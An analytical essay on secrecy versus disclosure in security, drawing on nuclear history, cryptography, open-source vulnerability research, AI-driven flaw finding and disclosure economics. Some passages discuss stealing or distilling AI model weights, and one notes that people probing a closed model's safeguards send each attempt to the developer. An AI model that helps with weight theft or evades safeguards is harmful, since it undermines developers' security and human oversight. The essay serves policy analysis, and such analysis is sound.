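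The Livermore weapons laboratory later ran a more careful test, called the Nth Country Experiment. From 1964 to 1967, it had a few physicists with new doctorates design a bomb from unclassified sources. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, to prevent unspoken hints. Wellerstein (2012) warned against citing the result as proof that designing a bomb is easy, because the government had blacked out most of the report and the surviving parts of an internal critique suggest that the designers were too confident. Documents later published by the National Security Archive (2025) support the designers. A State Department notice called the design workable, and the Livermore physicist who introduced their briefings called the experiment a success. The calculations are still secret. The designers were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and, unlike the wartime scientists,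 knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the activist Howard Morland, had used public sources. A judge temporarily banned the article, but the appeal judges doubted that what Morland had pieced together from available information could be a secret. The government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the magazine published the article. By suing, the government had confirmed that Morland was at least roughly right. Wellerstein similarly argues, in discussing the Pennsylvania book, that a failed attempt at censorship turns speculation into confirmed information.

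These leaks, thefts and independent discoveries did less to spread nuclear weapons than one might expect. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Treaties and alliances explain some of that, and so does the difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium, which the National Security Archive considers the biggest barrier. The Nth Country designers needed only paper and some computer time, but the report on their experiment estimated that a country building the bomb would need plutonium facilities costing $60 million in 1960s money and several hundred people to run them.

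### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Rediscovery can make a secret worthless even if nobody leaks it. Around 1970 James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one a few months later. GCHQ did not make this work public until December 1997.

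By then public-key cryptography was in use around the world. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, announced the equivalent of Cocks's method, which became known by their initials, RSA. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret for 24 years, but it lost any exclusive use of the method in less than four, and after that the secrecy mainly hid who had invented it first.

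It is hard to know how typical this case is, because any GCHQ discoveries that outsiders haven't matched are still secret. But it does show that a secret isn't necessarily safe just because nobody has leaked it. When clever people are working on the same problems in public, how soon they catch up may matter much more than whether anyone leaks the secret.

### What AI developers can guard

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a new language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files online for anyone to download. A RAND study of how to protect weights (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had sent LLaMA to many people outside the company, so that leak is weak evidence about the risk to developers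 that keep their weights in-house.

Those developers have some advantages. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on AI and security and concluded that weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets. A leading model takes up terabytes of storage, and hardly anyone who uses it needs to read the weights, because staff and customers can send questions to a guarded computer and get answers back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. If the only connection out of the data centre carried 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than seven months to copy it. A busy service has to send data out much faster than that, so the developer would also have to check that the outgoing data contains only answers.

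An idea for training a better model may take one sentence to explain, and any researcher who knows it can repeat it to an outsider. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways such ideas can leak. The experts consulted for the report were especially worried about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or over drinks. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who learned two years' worth of ideas could match a model's performance using about an eighth of the computing power.

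The main defence is to let each researcher know only part of what the organisation knows, which in Grimes's terms lowers *N*. At the strictest levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the developer would also restrict its researchers' travel and conversations. These restrictions slow the research they are meant to protect. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen America's wartime science, raised the same difficulty in a memorandum to President Truman in September 1945. He wrote that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* reproduces part of the memorandum.

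In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, concludes that developers should concentrate on protecting weights and accept that they will lose many of their ideas. He compares weights with nuclear weapons, which governments have spent billions on guarding, with good results. The comparison fits the history of the bomb well, since governments guarded the material better than the designs. But a thief can copy stolen weights as many times as he likes, which he can't do with stolen plutonium.

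Guarding the weights also does not protect against distillation, in which someone sends a closed model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In March 2023 a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples that it had generated with an OpenAI model, at a total cost of less than $600. Distillation is a form of inference from what the keeper of a secret has to show, and Brundage sees no easy way to prevent it without making the product less useful. He also thinks people exaggerate it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some people suspected that it had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's o1. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof, and R1 was in any case still behind OpenAI's best models on various tests.

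R1 is probably better evidence of rediscovery. OpenAI had announced o1 only four months earlier and had kept the details of its training secret, but it did say that the model learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek used a similar approach. Like the physicists at Livermore, its researchers knew that their goal was achievable. A developer that stopped all theft would still face competitors who could rediscover its methods.

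### Secrecy as a way to buy time

Defenders of secrecy can accept nearly all of this. After the war, many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb argued that there was no secret to keep, because physicists anywhere could discover the same facts about nature. Wellerstein thinks they assumed secrecy was meant to secure a permanent monopoly. Generals like Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, only wanted building a bomb to take other countries longer and cost them more, and didn't mind that the secret would eventually get out.

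By that standard, a secret only has to last until it is no longer needed. Fermi's result on carbon had to stay secret until Germany surrendered, and it did. For an AI developer, giving defenders access a few months before everyone else may be enough. So the case for openness needs more than premise 1. It also has to show that the secret will get out before the delay has served its purpose.

The value of a temporary secret depends partly on what its keeper does with the time. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, during which talks on international control of atomic energy failed. The monopoly wasn't worth much as a threat either, and spying reduced its value as well as its length. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and that Stalin knew from Fuchs how few there were.

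People who keep secrets are also bad at guessing how long they will last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast that the Soviet Union would need five years to build an atomic bomb, which is close to what historians now think it would have taken without spies. But in 1948 Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970. Even if the keepers knew that a secret would last five years on average, with a constant rate of loss, it would still have an 18% chance of being lost within the first year. They may also not notice that a secret has been lost. Until shortly before Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, the Americans had been planning around a secret that Moscow had had since 1945.

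## Whether more examiners find more flaws

If a design is likely to leak eventually, its owner may as well publish it and let outsiders look for mistakes. Premise 3 is that this works, and programmers have a saying for it: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer, called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Raymond's more careful version, in *Release Early, Release Often*, is that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". Torvalds corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem usually isn't the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

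Raymond's explanation is that people use a program in different ways and bring different skills to it, so a bug that baffles one person may be obvious to another. This variety helps most with bugs that users notice. Anyone whose word processor crashes knows that something is wrong, but a program with a security flaw may do everything its users want for years. Schneier (1999), in *Open Source and Security*, even wrote that no amount of ordinary testing can uncover a security flaw, and that experts have to examine the code.

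Schneier thought that publishing the code was the cheapest way to get experts to do that. Microsoft designed PPTP, its protocol for private network connections, without outside review. After it published the protocol, Schneier's company found serious flaws, and Microsoft quickly fixed some of them. But his two conditions still applied: people have to study the code, and developers have to fix the flaws promptly. He said he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. Hall and colleagues say that the people who benefit from open-source software don't have a matching incentive to work on it, which is a reason to doubt that projects will reliably meet either condition.

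### Anderson's equivalence argument

Publishing source code also helps attackers look for flaws. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions it helps attackers and defenders equally. He set out the argument again in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

Testers tend to find the most easily triggered flaws first, so the ones that remain are harder to find. Anderson and two colleagues showed that in a large program, after *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of hitting another flaw in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. Doubling the testing time therefore roughly halves the failure rate.

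Now suppose that the owner hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers work at 1/λ of their former speed. But the testers worked under the same handicap, so their *t* hours did only as much good as *t*/λ hours with the source, and more flaws remain. The rate at which attackers find flaws is then

(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*,

which is exactly what it was when the code was public.

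For example, let *K* be 1 and λ be 5, the top of the range that Anderson cites for mature systems. If testers spend 10,000 hours on an open program, an attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find another flaw. If they spend 10,000 hours on a closed program, they do only 2,000 hours' worth of good. An attacker with the source would need just 2,000 hours to find a flaw, but this attacker doesn't have it, works five times more slowly, and needs 10,000. (The owner's employees can read the code, of course. Anderson expected tens of thousands of outside testers to matter more than a few dozen employees.)

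The cancellation depends on the failure rate falling in proportion to 1/*t*. If it fell as 1/*t*^*p*, attackers would find flaws in the closed program at λ^(*p* − 1) times the rate for the open one. When repairs hardly reduce the supply of flaws, *p* is close to 0, and with λ = 5 hiding the code makes attackers about five times slower to find flaws and leaves the program hardly any worse. When *p* is 2, hiding the code makes attackers five times faster, because the lost testing would have lowered the failure rate so much.

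Anderson did not think real systems were equivalent. His argument assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes them immediately. He compared it to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. Real auctions don't, and economists use the theorem to work out where to look for the reasons.

Open and closed programs can differ in both the amount and the quality of testing they receive. The argument compares them after the same *t* hours, whereas Linus's law amounts to a claim that publication increases *t*. People were reporting about fifty flaws a year in both Windows and Linux, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have been much more reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux had better code to begin with, or users who were better at reporting problems. He also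 thought that people who want to break a product test it better than people paid by its maker. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they put a great deal of energy into breaking the encryption.

Obscurity can keep examiners away for a long time. For about 20 years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect cash machine PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and others soon found many more, which made the processors largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so finding one made it easier to find the next.

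Repairs are often slow as well. According to figures Anderson cites, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. He once told a company about a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the entire notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

Attackers also have an advantage that doesn't depend on openness, since they need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, with about a 0.1% chance that they included the one the attacker found.

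### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Anderson's example suggests that a defender can work very hard and change almost nothing. *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, looked for evidence of this. Rescorla selected 1,391 flaws from ICAT, an American government index of software flaws, keeping those in widely used programs whose age he could estimate. If finding flaws depleted the supply, people should have found fewer in a given program as it got older.

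He couldn't find a reliable decline in any of the four programs he examined separately, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they had first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear one. Combining all the data did produce a decline, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, but he warned that this overstates the depletion because recent programs haven't existed long enough to have old flaws. (Rescorla's own text gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. The figure of 2.8 follows from the curve he fitted.)

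Rescorla drew a disturbing conclusion. Suppose that a researcher finds a new flaw. Announcing it along with a fix causes damage *C*pub, because attackers read the announcement and many users are slow to install the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, no damage occurs unless a criminal rediscovers the flaw, which has probability *p*r. The criminals then do damage *C*priv in secret, and the public damage follows when someone notices. Announcing the flaw is better only if

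*p*r × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If the secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, *p*r, the chance that someone will find a particular flaw again, has to be above 80%. But that chance is tiny if a program has a practically endless supply of flaws. Rescorla admitted that people do sometimes rediscover flaws. He excluded research into new kinds of flaw from his argument, because it teaches people something general, and noted that a company able to fix flaws without revealing them faces a different calculation. He recommended spending somewhat less effort on finding flaws and more on getting people to install fixes.

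Ozment and Schechter replied with better data in *Milk or Wine* in 2006. They chose OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have always put security first. They reasoned that if even this system didn't improve with age, others probably wouldn't either. ICAT often doesn't list all the old versions that contain a flaw, which makes flaws seem newer than they are. They instead used the records of changes to OpenBSD's code to date each of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005.

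Of those flaws, 87 had been in the code since before the study began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. (The two halves add up to 86, one short of the total.) A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, but it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the ones reported. In that model, the only one of seven that fitted the data acceptably, the rate of discovery eventually falls roughly as 1/*t*, as Anderson's argument requires.

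In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020, with 263 flaws in OpenBSD, and added 1,630 flaws in the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became more secure over time, though developers didn't necessarily write safer new code. Firefox had nearly ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD, but they survived for less time on average. The researchers think this may be because Firefox has far more developers, several test versions of each release and a good system for tracking bugs, as Linus's law would predict.

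These results make Rescorla's strongest claim, that there may be no depletion at all, hard to maintain for carefully run projects. They are weaker evidence for openness, because neither study includes a closed program for comparison, and nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws or how hard they looked. The number of reports would also fall if researchers lost interest in OpenBSD's old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more people fix more flaws, or because a project with more known flaws assigns more people to fix them.

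### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. From 2012 until April 2014 it contained a flaw called Heartbleed, which let attackers read pieces of a server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a paper by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, estimates that up to half of popular secure websites might have lost passwords or encryption keys this way. Anybody could have read the faulty code during those two years, but few people did. The library had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it.

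Openness did contribute to the discovery. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the flaw while reviewing the source code. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time, using a testing tool that didn't depend on reading the source. The 500 most popular websites all installed the fix within 48 hours, but the fix didn't help with keys that attackers might already have taken. Three weeks later, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, had not been replaced, and over 87% had not been canceled (Dumitraș, 2014).

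Technology companies then began paying for work on OpenSSL. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes a month and had found and fixed 91 flaws. The code had been public all along, so the improvement came from money and attention. A count of known flaws is a poor measure of security, since OpenSSL's record looked much better when hardly anyone was checking the code.

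### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into it, a deliberate flaw that would have let its author take control of other people's computers. Jia Tan had spent about two years making useful contributions, until the volunteer who ran the project shared control of it. Companies don't usually give outsiders that kind of access for contributing helpful code, so in this respect openness made the attack easier.

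Public review missed the backdoor, partly because one part of it was only in the packages that the project distributed, not in the source code that developers normally read. In March, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to some test computers were using an odd amount of processing power. He traced the problem through the code and reported what he found in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Contrary to Schneier's rule, a user had found a security flaw because software was running badly.

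Freund concluded that the person making the changes was probably involved, and Delalande (2024) quoted this judgement in a reply a few hours later. The backdoor had been circulating for about five weeks. According to Linux Compatible, most of the affected Linux distributions were very new or took every update immediately, so few important servers had the backdoor yet.

Freund's discovery is weak evidence for Linus's law, because plenty of people could have looked and only he did, prompted by something the attacker could easily have removed. Openness gave him the means to follow up his suspicion. Customers of SolarWinds, a company that sells closed network-management software, had no such means in 2020, when spies hid a backdoor in its updates. It went unnoticed for about nine months. Two cases are too few to show whether this difference is typical.

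### When AI does the examining

Heartbleed and xz both happened because too few people had the skill and patience to read dull code. AI models can read such code without tiring, and by 2026 they were skilled enough to find flaws in it. That April, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing began using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software.

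Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The table shows what happened to those 6,202.

| High- or critical-severity flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, of any severity | 1,587 |
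| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of the checkers came from six independent security firms. They found that 90.6% of the flaws they examined were real, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Aspen Digital's summer 2026 overview of AI and security puts the number of confirmed serious flaws at 1,587, but the correct figure is 1,094. The 530 reports include some unchecked findings, because certain maintainers asked to receive the model's findings directly. Anthropic expected the scan to eventually yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the unchecked findings were real and serious as often as the checked ones.

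Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to totals that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The known patches amount to 6% of the reported flaws, compared with 14% for serious flaws alone. Aspen Digital was still using the May figures at least two months later.

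Some of the flaws were in code with a good reputation for security, such as WolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. The model found a flaw in WolfSSL that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The code was public, so human reviewers could have looked for the flaw for as long as it had existed. The developers have since fixed it.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the search for flaws but complained that almost nothing had been patched. He also thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic says that describing unpatched flaws would endanger the people who use the software. That is a fair reason to withhold those details for a while, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. VulnCheck, a security company, compared Anthropic's public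 records with the experience of one maintainer who had received five findings. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real flaw. Five findings are too few to contradict the 90.6% figure, but they show how much work is left to the maintainer.

### Mozilla and the volunteers

Mozilla had much better results. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The 1,630 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected for 2011 to 2020 average about 180 a year, so Mozilla fixed roughly a year and a half's worth in one release, though the two counts may define a flaw slightly differently. These flaws were still in Firefox even though its code has been public for over twenty years.

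The same model had searched the volunteers' projects, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, and it can send updates to its users automatically. Anthropic also reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the difference in speed largely to these companies repairing their own code. In open-source projects, someone has to write a report, and a volunteer has to read it and find time to act on it.

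Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, partly because of AI-generated bug reports. Many of these reports are poor quality, according to Anthropic. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If a lone maintainer can fix one flaw every two weeks and receives one report a week, 26 reports will be waiting after a year. Another examiner who also sends one report a week would raise that backlog to 78 without making the software any safer.

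Anthropic gives two other explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that projects didn't announce. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to how many of the flaws will eventually be fixed. The requests to slow down are better evidence of a shortage, because maintainers who could keep up would have had no reason to make them.

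Torvalds's remark that finding a problem is the bigger challenge was true of most software for decades, but it no longer is. AI has made Schneier's first condition, that someone must actually look, easy to meet even for obscure libraries and boring code. His second condition is now the harder one to meet. Skilled people's time is still scarce, but it is now needed for checking reports and writing safe repairs. Rescorla's own data gave doubtful support to his advice to put more effort into fixes, but the advice suits 2026 fairly well. In Anderson's terms, AI supplies an enormous amount of testing, but the assumption that someone fixes each flaw immediately is even further from true than before.

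Cheap AI examiners also weaken premise 3 as a reason to publish. An owner who wanted thousands of hours of free inspection used to have to show the code to volunteers. A company can now have a model read its code and keep the code private. Anthropic reports that Oracle, which sells a lot of closed software, is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Customers still have to trust what such a company says about its code, and outsiders can still notice things that the owner would rather ignore.

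Some of the money is starting to go to fixing flaws. Anthropic is supporting Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers handle bug reports, and in July the American government announced a clearinghouse for flaws called Gold Eagle. Aspen Digital lists several other schemes for scanning and patching open-source software, and notes that most give maintainers no power over how the schemes are run.

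## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

AI tools that find flaws can help attackers or defenders, and so can a published design or research paper. Premise 2 is that disclosure helps defenders more. The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from international relations, where scholars have mostly applied it to weapons such as the machine gun. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extends it to knowledge such as research results. The balance varies too much between cases for anyone to prove or refute premise 2 in general, but several researchers have tried to work out what the balance depends on.

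### Ambushes and firewalls

Swire's 2004 paper sorts disclosures by their effects on attackers and defenders. A disclosure may help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. It may also help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Cybersecurity Wiki lists the four combinations, which Swire named after typical cases.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
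|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: facts that anyone can look up | Open source: the code of a widely used program |
| Much help to attackers | Military: the site of an ambush | Information sharing: intelligence passed between the FBI and the CIA |

Information sharing is the hard case because attackers and defenders both stand to gain a lot from it. A natural response is to tell only selected defenders, which is also the idea behind a defender-first window.

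In his 2001 draft, Swire argued that how much disclosure helps attackers depends on how often they can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn. Suppose a fort has twelve approaches, eleven of them mined. A single raider who knows nothing has a one in twelve chance of getting in. If raiders keep coming and remember which approaches killed earlier raiders, they will need 6.5 attempts on average and never more than twelve. If the defenders move the mines at random after every raid, remembering doesn't help, and the average rises to twelve with no upper limit.

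Few armies would accept those losses, so hiding the mines works. Secrecy does much less to protect a firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network. Sending it a probe takes almost no effort, and the hacker can tell when one gets through. Hackers can then post the method online for use against every other company with the same firewall. Swire reported that the American military's computers were already facing more than 10,000 attacks a month in 2001. Disclosure also helps the defenders more with a firewall than with an ambush, where the soldiers already know their own positions. The firewall's maker can repair a flaw that outsiders report, and its customers, who are strangers to one another, need to hear about the repair.

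Intruders can learn about a firewall by testing it, but Swire thought they might never notice a program that watches a network for them, just as they might never notice a hidden camera. People who watch in secret have to avoid revealing it when they use what they learn. After British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, they made it look as if the text had leaked from inside the Mexican government, so that Germany would keep using its codes. Attackers also can't easily rehearse a full-scale attack on something like a national power grid, so a hidden defence there may well surprise them.

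### What attackers can learn in private

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, told the Full Disclosure list that Swire's paper was "academic fluff". Swire had used a software version of the twelve approaches, in which eleven of the ways to tamper with a program would freeze it permanently. Swire thought a hacker with only one copy would hesitate to touch it. Aitel explained the next day that a researcher who has a copy also controls the machine it runs on, and so can restore the program and try again without limit. Swire answered that this isn't possible with a program on somebody else's computer, and that Aitel had confirmed how much the number of attempts matters. Aitel thought Swire was confusing two meanings of "attack", the private study of a program for flaws and the final break-in, which is all the victim sees.

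Aitel was right about the example, but it fits Swire's general rule. Attackers have unlimited attempts at software that anyone can buy, so hiding its flaws gives little protection. Aitel also mentioned an exception, web applications, where attackers have to look for flaws on a machine they don't control. He called these one of very few such cases, which is no longer true, because closed AI models are also an exception. People trying to get around a closed model's safeguards have to send each attempt to the developer, who can record it and change the safeguards, whereas someone with the weights can experiment unobserved.

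Aitel also complained that comparisons with the physical world mislead people. He asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" A hack can go unnoticed, while anyone would notice a stolen chair. Swire (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, defended the comparison, arguing that a firewall and the guards at a gate do similar work, and that thinking about both shows why openness is more often right for networks. But that doesn't answer Aitel's question. Defenders who can't see what attackers have learned may keep relying on a secret the attackers already know.

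Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, called Swire's work a "great paper" but made a related criticism. He said Swire rates how much attackers learn only as high or low, and that defenders who underestimate the amount will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate.

The two men also discussed whether attackers already know about most flaws. Swire compared open-source advocates, who assume they do, to economists who believe that share prices reflect everything anyone knows. If the advocates were right, attackers would learn nothing new from a published flaw. Swire doubted that attackers were so well informed, because programmers had told him that finding flaws takes skill and hard work. Aitel replied that it can't be all that hard, since most people who do it earn more than a gas-station attendant and less than a first-year lawyer. Shostack pointed out that nobody knows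 how well the underground trade in flaws works. AI tools have since made finding flaws much cheaper, so the advocates' assumption is now closer to being true.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared actual attacks on flaws that their finders had announced to everyone with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Under full disclosure, attacks were more likely to begin, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. But researchers who compared the same two policies report in an LSE post that the attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders put countermeasures in place faster. They did not conclude that limited disclosure is better. Full disclosure of a flaw seems to help both sides a lot, so it fits Swire's information-sharing case better than his open-source one.

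### Whether a fix exists

Disclosure can speed up countermeasures only if countermeasures exist. Shevlane and Dafoe addressed this problem after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the largest version and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew comparisons with that field. Aaron Gokaslan, who reproduced the model with a fellow student at Brown University, objected to a delay of several months because people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

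Shevlane and Dafoe think such borrowing needs more care. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether attackers could use it. A publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. An intelligence agency may be too capable to gain much from a paper, and a bored teenager may not be capable enough, unless the paper comes with a program that applies the result. For AI research, the zone depends on what the researchers release. An original idea mostly helps strong laboratories, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford the training.

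Defenders, too, may already know what is disclosed or be unable to use it. How much disclosure helps them also depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it is to spread. These factors all favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and an automatic update can carry the fix to millions of machines.

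Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier defeated the police-access feature of the chip that contained Skipjack, showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths, who would have had to change locks by hand all over the world, called him irresponsible. The security case for disclosure is even weaker in nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Defences against a new disease can also take years to develop.

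Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against because so much of it exploits ordinary social habits. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch like a software flaw. Warning everyone to be suspicious also makes people distrust genuine calls and news. Software that detects fakes could help, but attackers can test their fakes against it and use only those it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which could still make it worthwhile.

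Their warning applies less directly to AI models that find software flaws, because those flaws can be fixed with a patch. But the outcome then depends heavily on how much defenders patch. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders with equally good tools each have a chance *p* of finding each flaw. If the defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws on average. That is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and about 1 when it is 0.99. Giving everyone a better tool helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe described in 2019.

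If defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers are left with 100*p*(1 − *p*/2) flaws. This number rises to 50 as the tools approach perfection. Better tools can eventually reduce it only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. Maintainers who are already asking for fewer reports may well be fixing less than that.

### How long to wait before disclosing

Someone who finds a fixable flaw can delay publishing it to give the company time to prepare a patch. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, worked out how much time a body acting in the public interest should allow, such as CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws. They found that companies typically release patches later than would be best for society, so the body should shorten the delay to make companies release them sooner.

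A simplified example shows why. Suppose a faster patch costs more, so the company spends $360 million divided by *t* to deliver one in *t* days. Until the patch arrives, attackers who have found the flaw on their own do an average of $100,000 of damage a day. The total cost is lowest at 60 days, when the company spends $6 million on the patch and attackers do $6 million of damage. But if the company bears only a quarter of the damage, it will prefer to take 120 days. Its own costs then fall from $7.5 million to $6 million, and everyone else's losses rise from $4.5 million to $9 million.

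Now suppose the coordinating body promises to publish after 60 days, and publication would raise the damage to at least $400,000 a day. The company would bear at least $100,000 of that for each day it was late, more than it would save by taking longer, so it delivers the patch on day 60. The threat works only because publication is harmful. If the company misses the deadline anyway, its customers suffer most of the damage.

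Arora and his colleagues also found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch. Their model suits a flaw that one company can repair. When an AI model can attack thousands of different systems, no single company can repair them all, so the developer has to consider how quickly many separate defenders will act.

### Who gets a substitute first

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adapts the same idea to AI models. Attackers may get a substitute for a withheld model, just as they may rediscover a flaw. Defenders have to put a model to use before it protects anything, just as a company has to write a patch. Commey adds that withholding a model may delay attackers and defenders by different lengths of time. A state agency can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign rival's release, but a small hospital or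 a volunteer maintainer often can't.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ*ₛ*, and that ordinary defenders do so at a rate λ*ᴅ*. The average wait is one divided by the rate. In his illustrative baseline, λ*ₛ* is 0.95 a year and λ*ᴅ* is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. He also discounts the future at a rate ρ, because having a capability next year counts for less than having it now. The discounted time that a group can expect to have the capability while the developer withholds the model is

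λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With his ρ of 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years with the capability for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. If the developer released the weights immediately, everyone would have 2.86. The expression always increases with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more time than defenders exactly when λₛ is greater than λᴅ.

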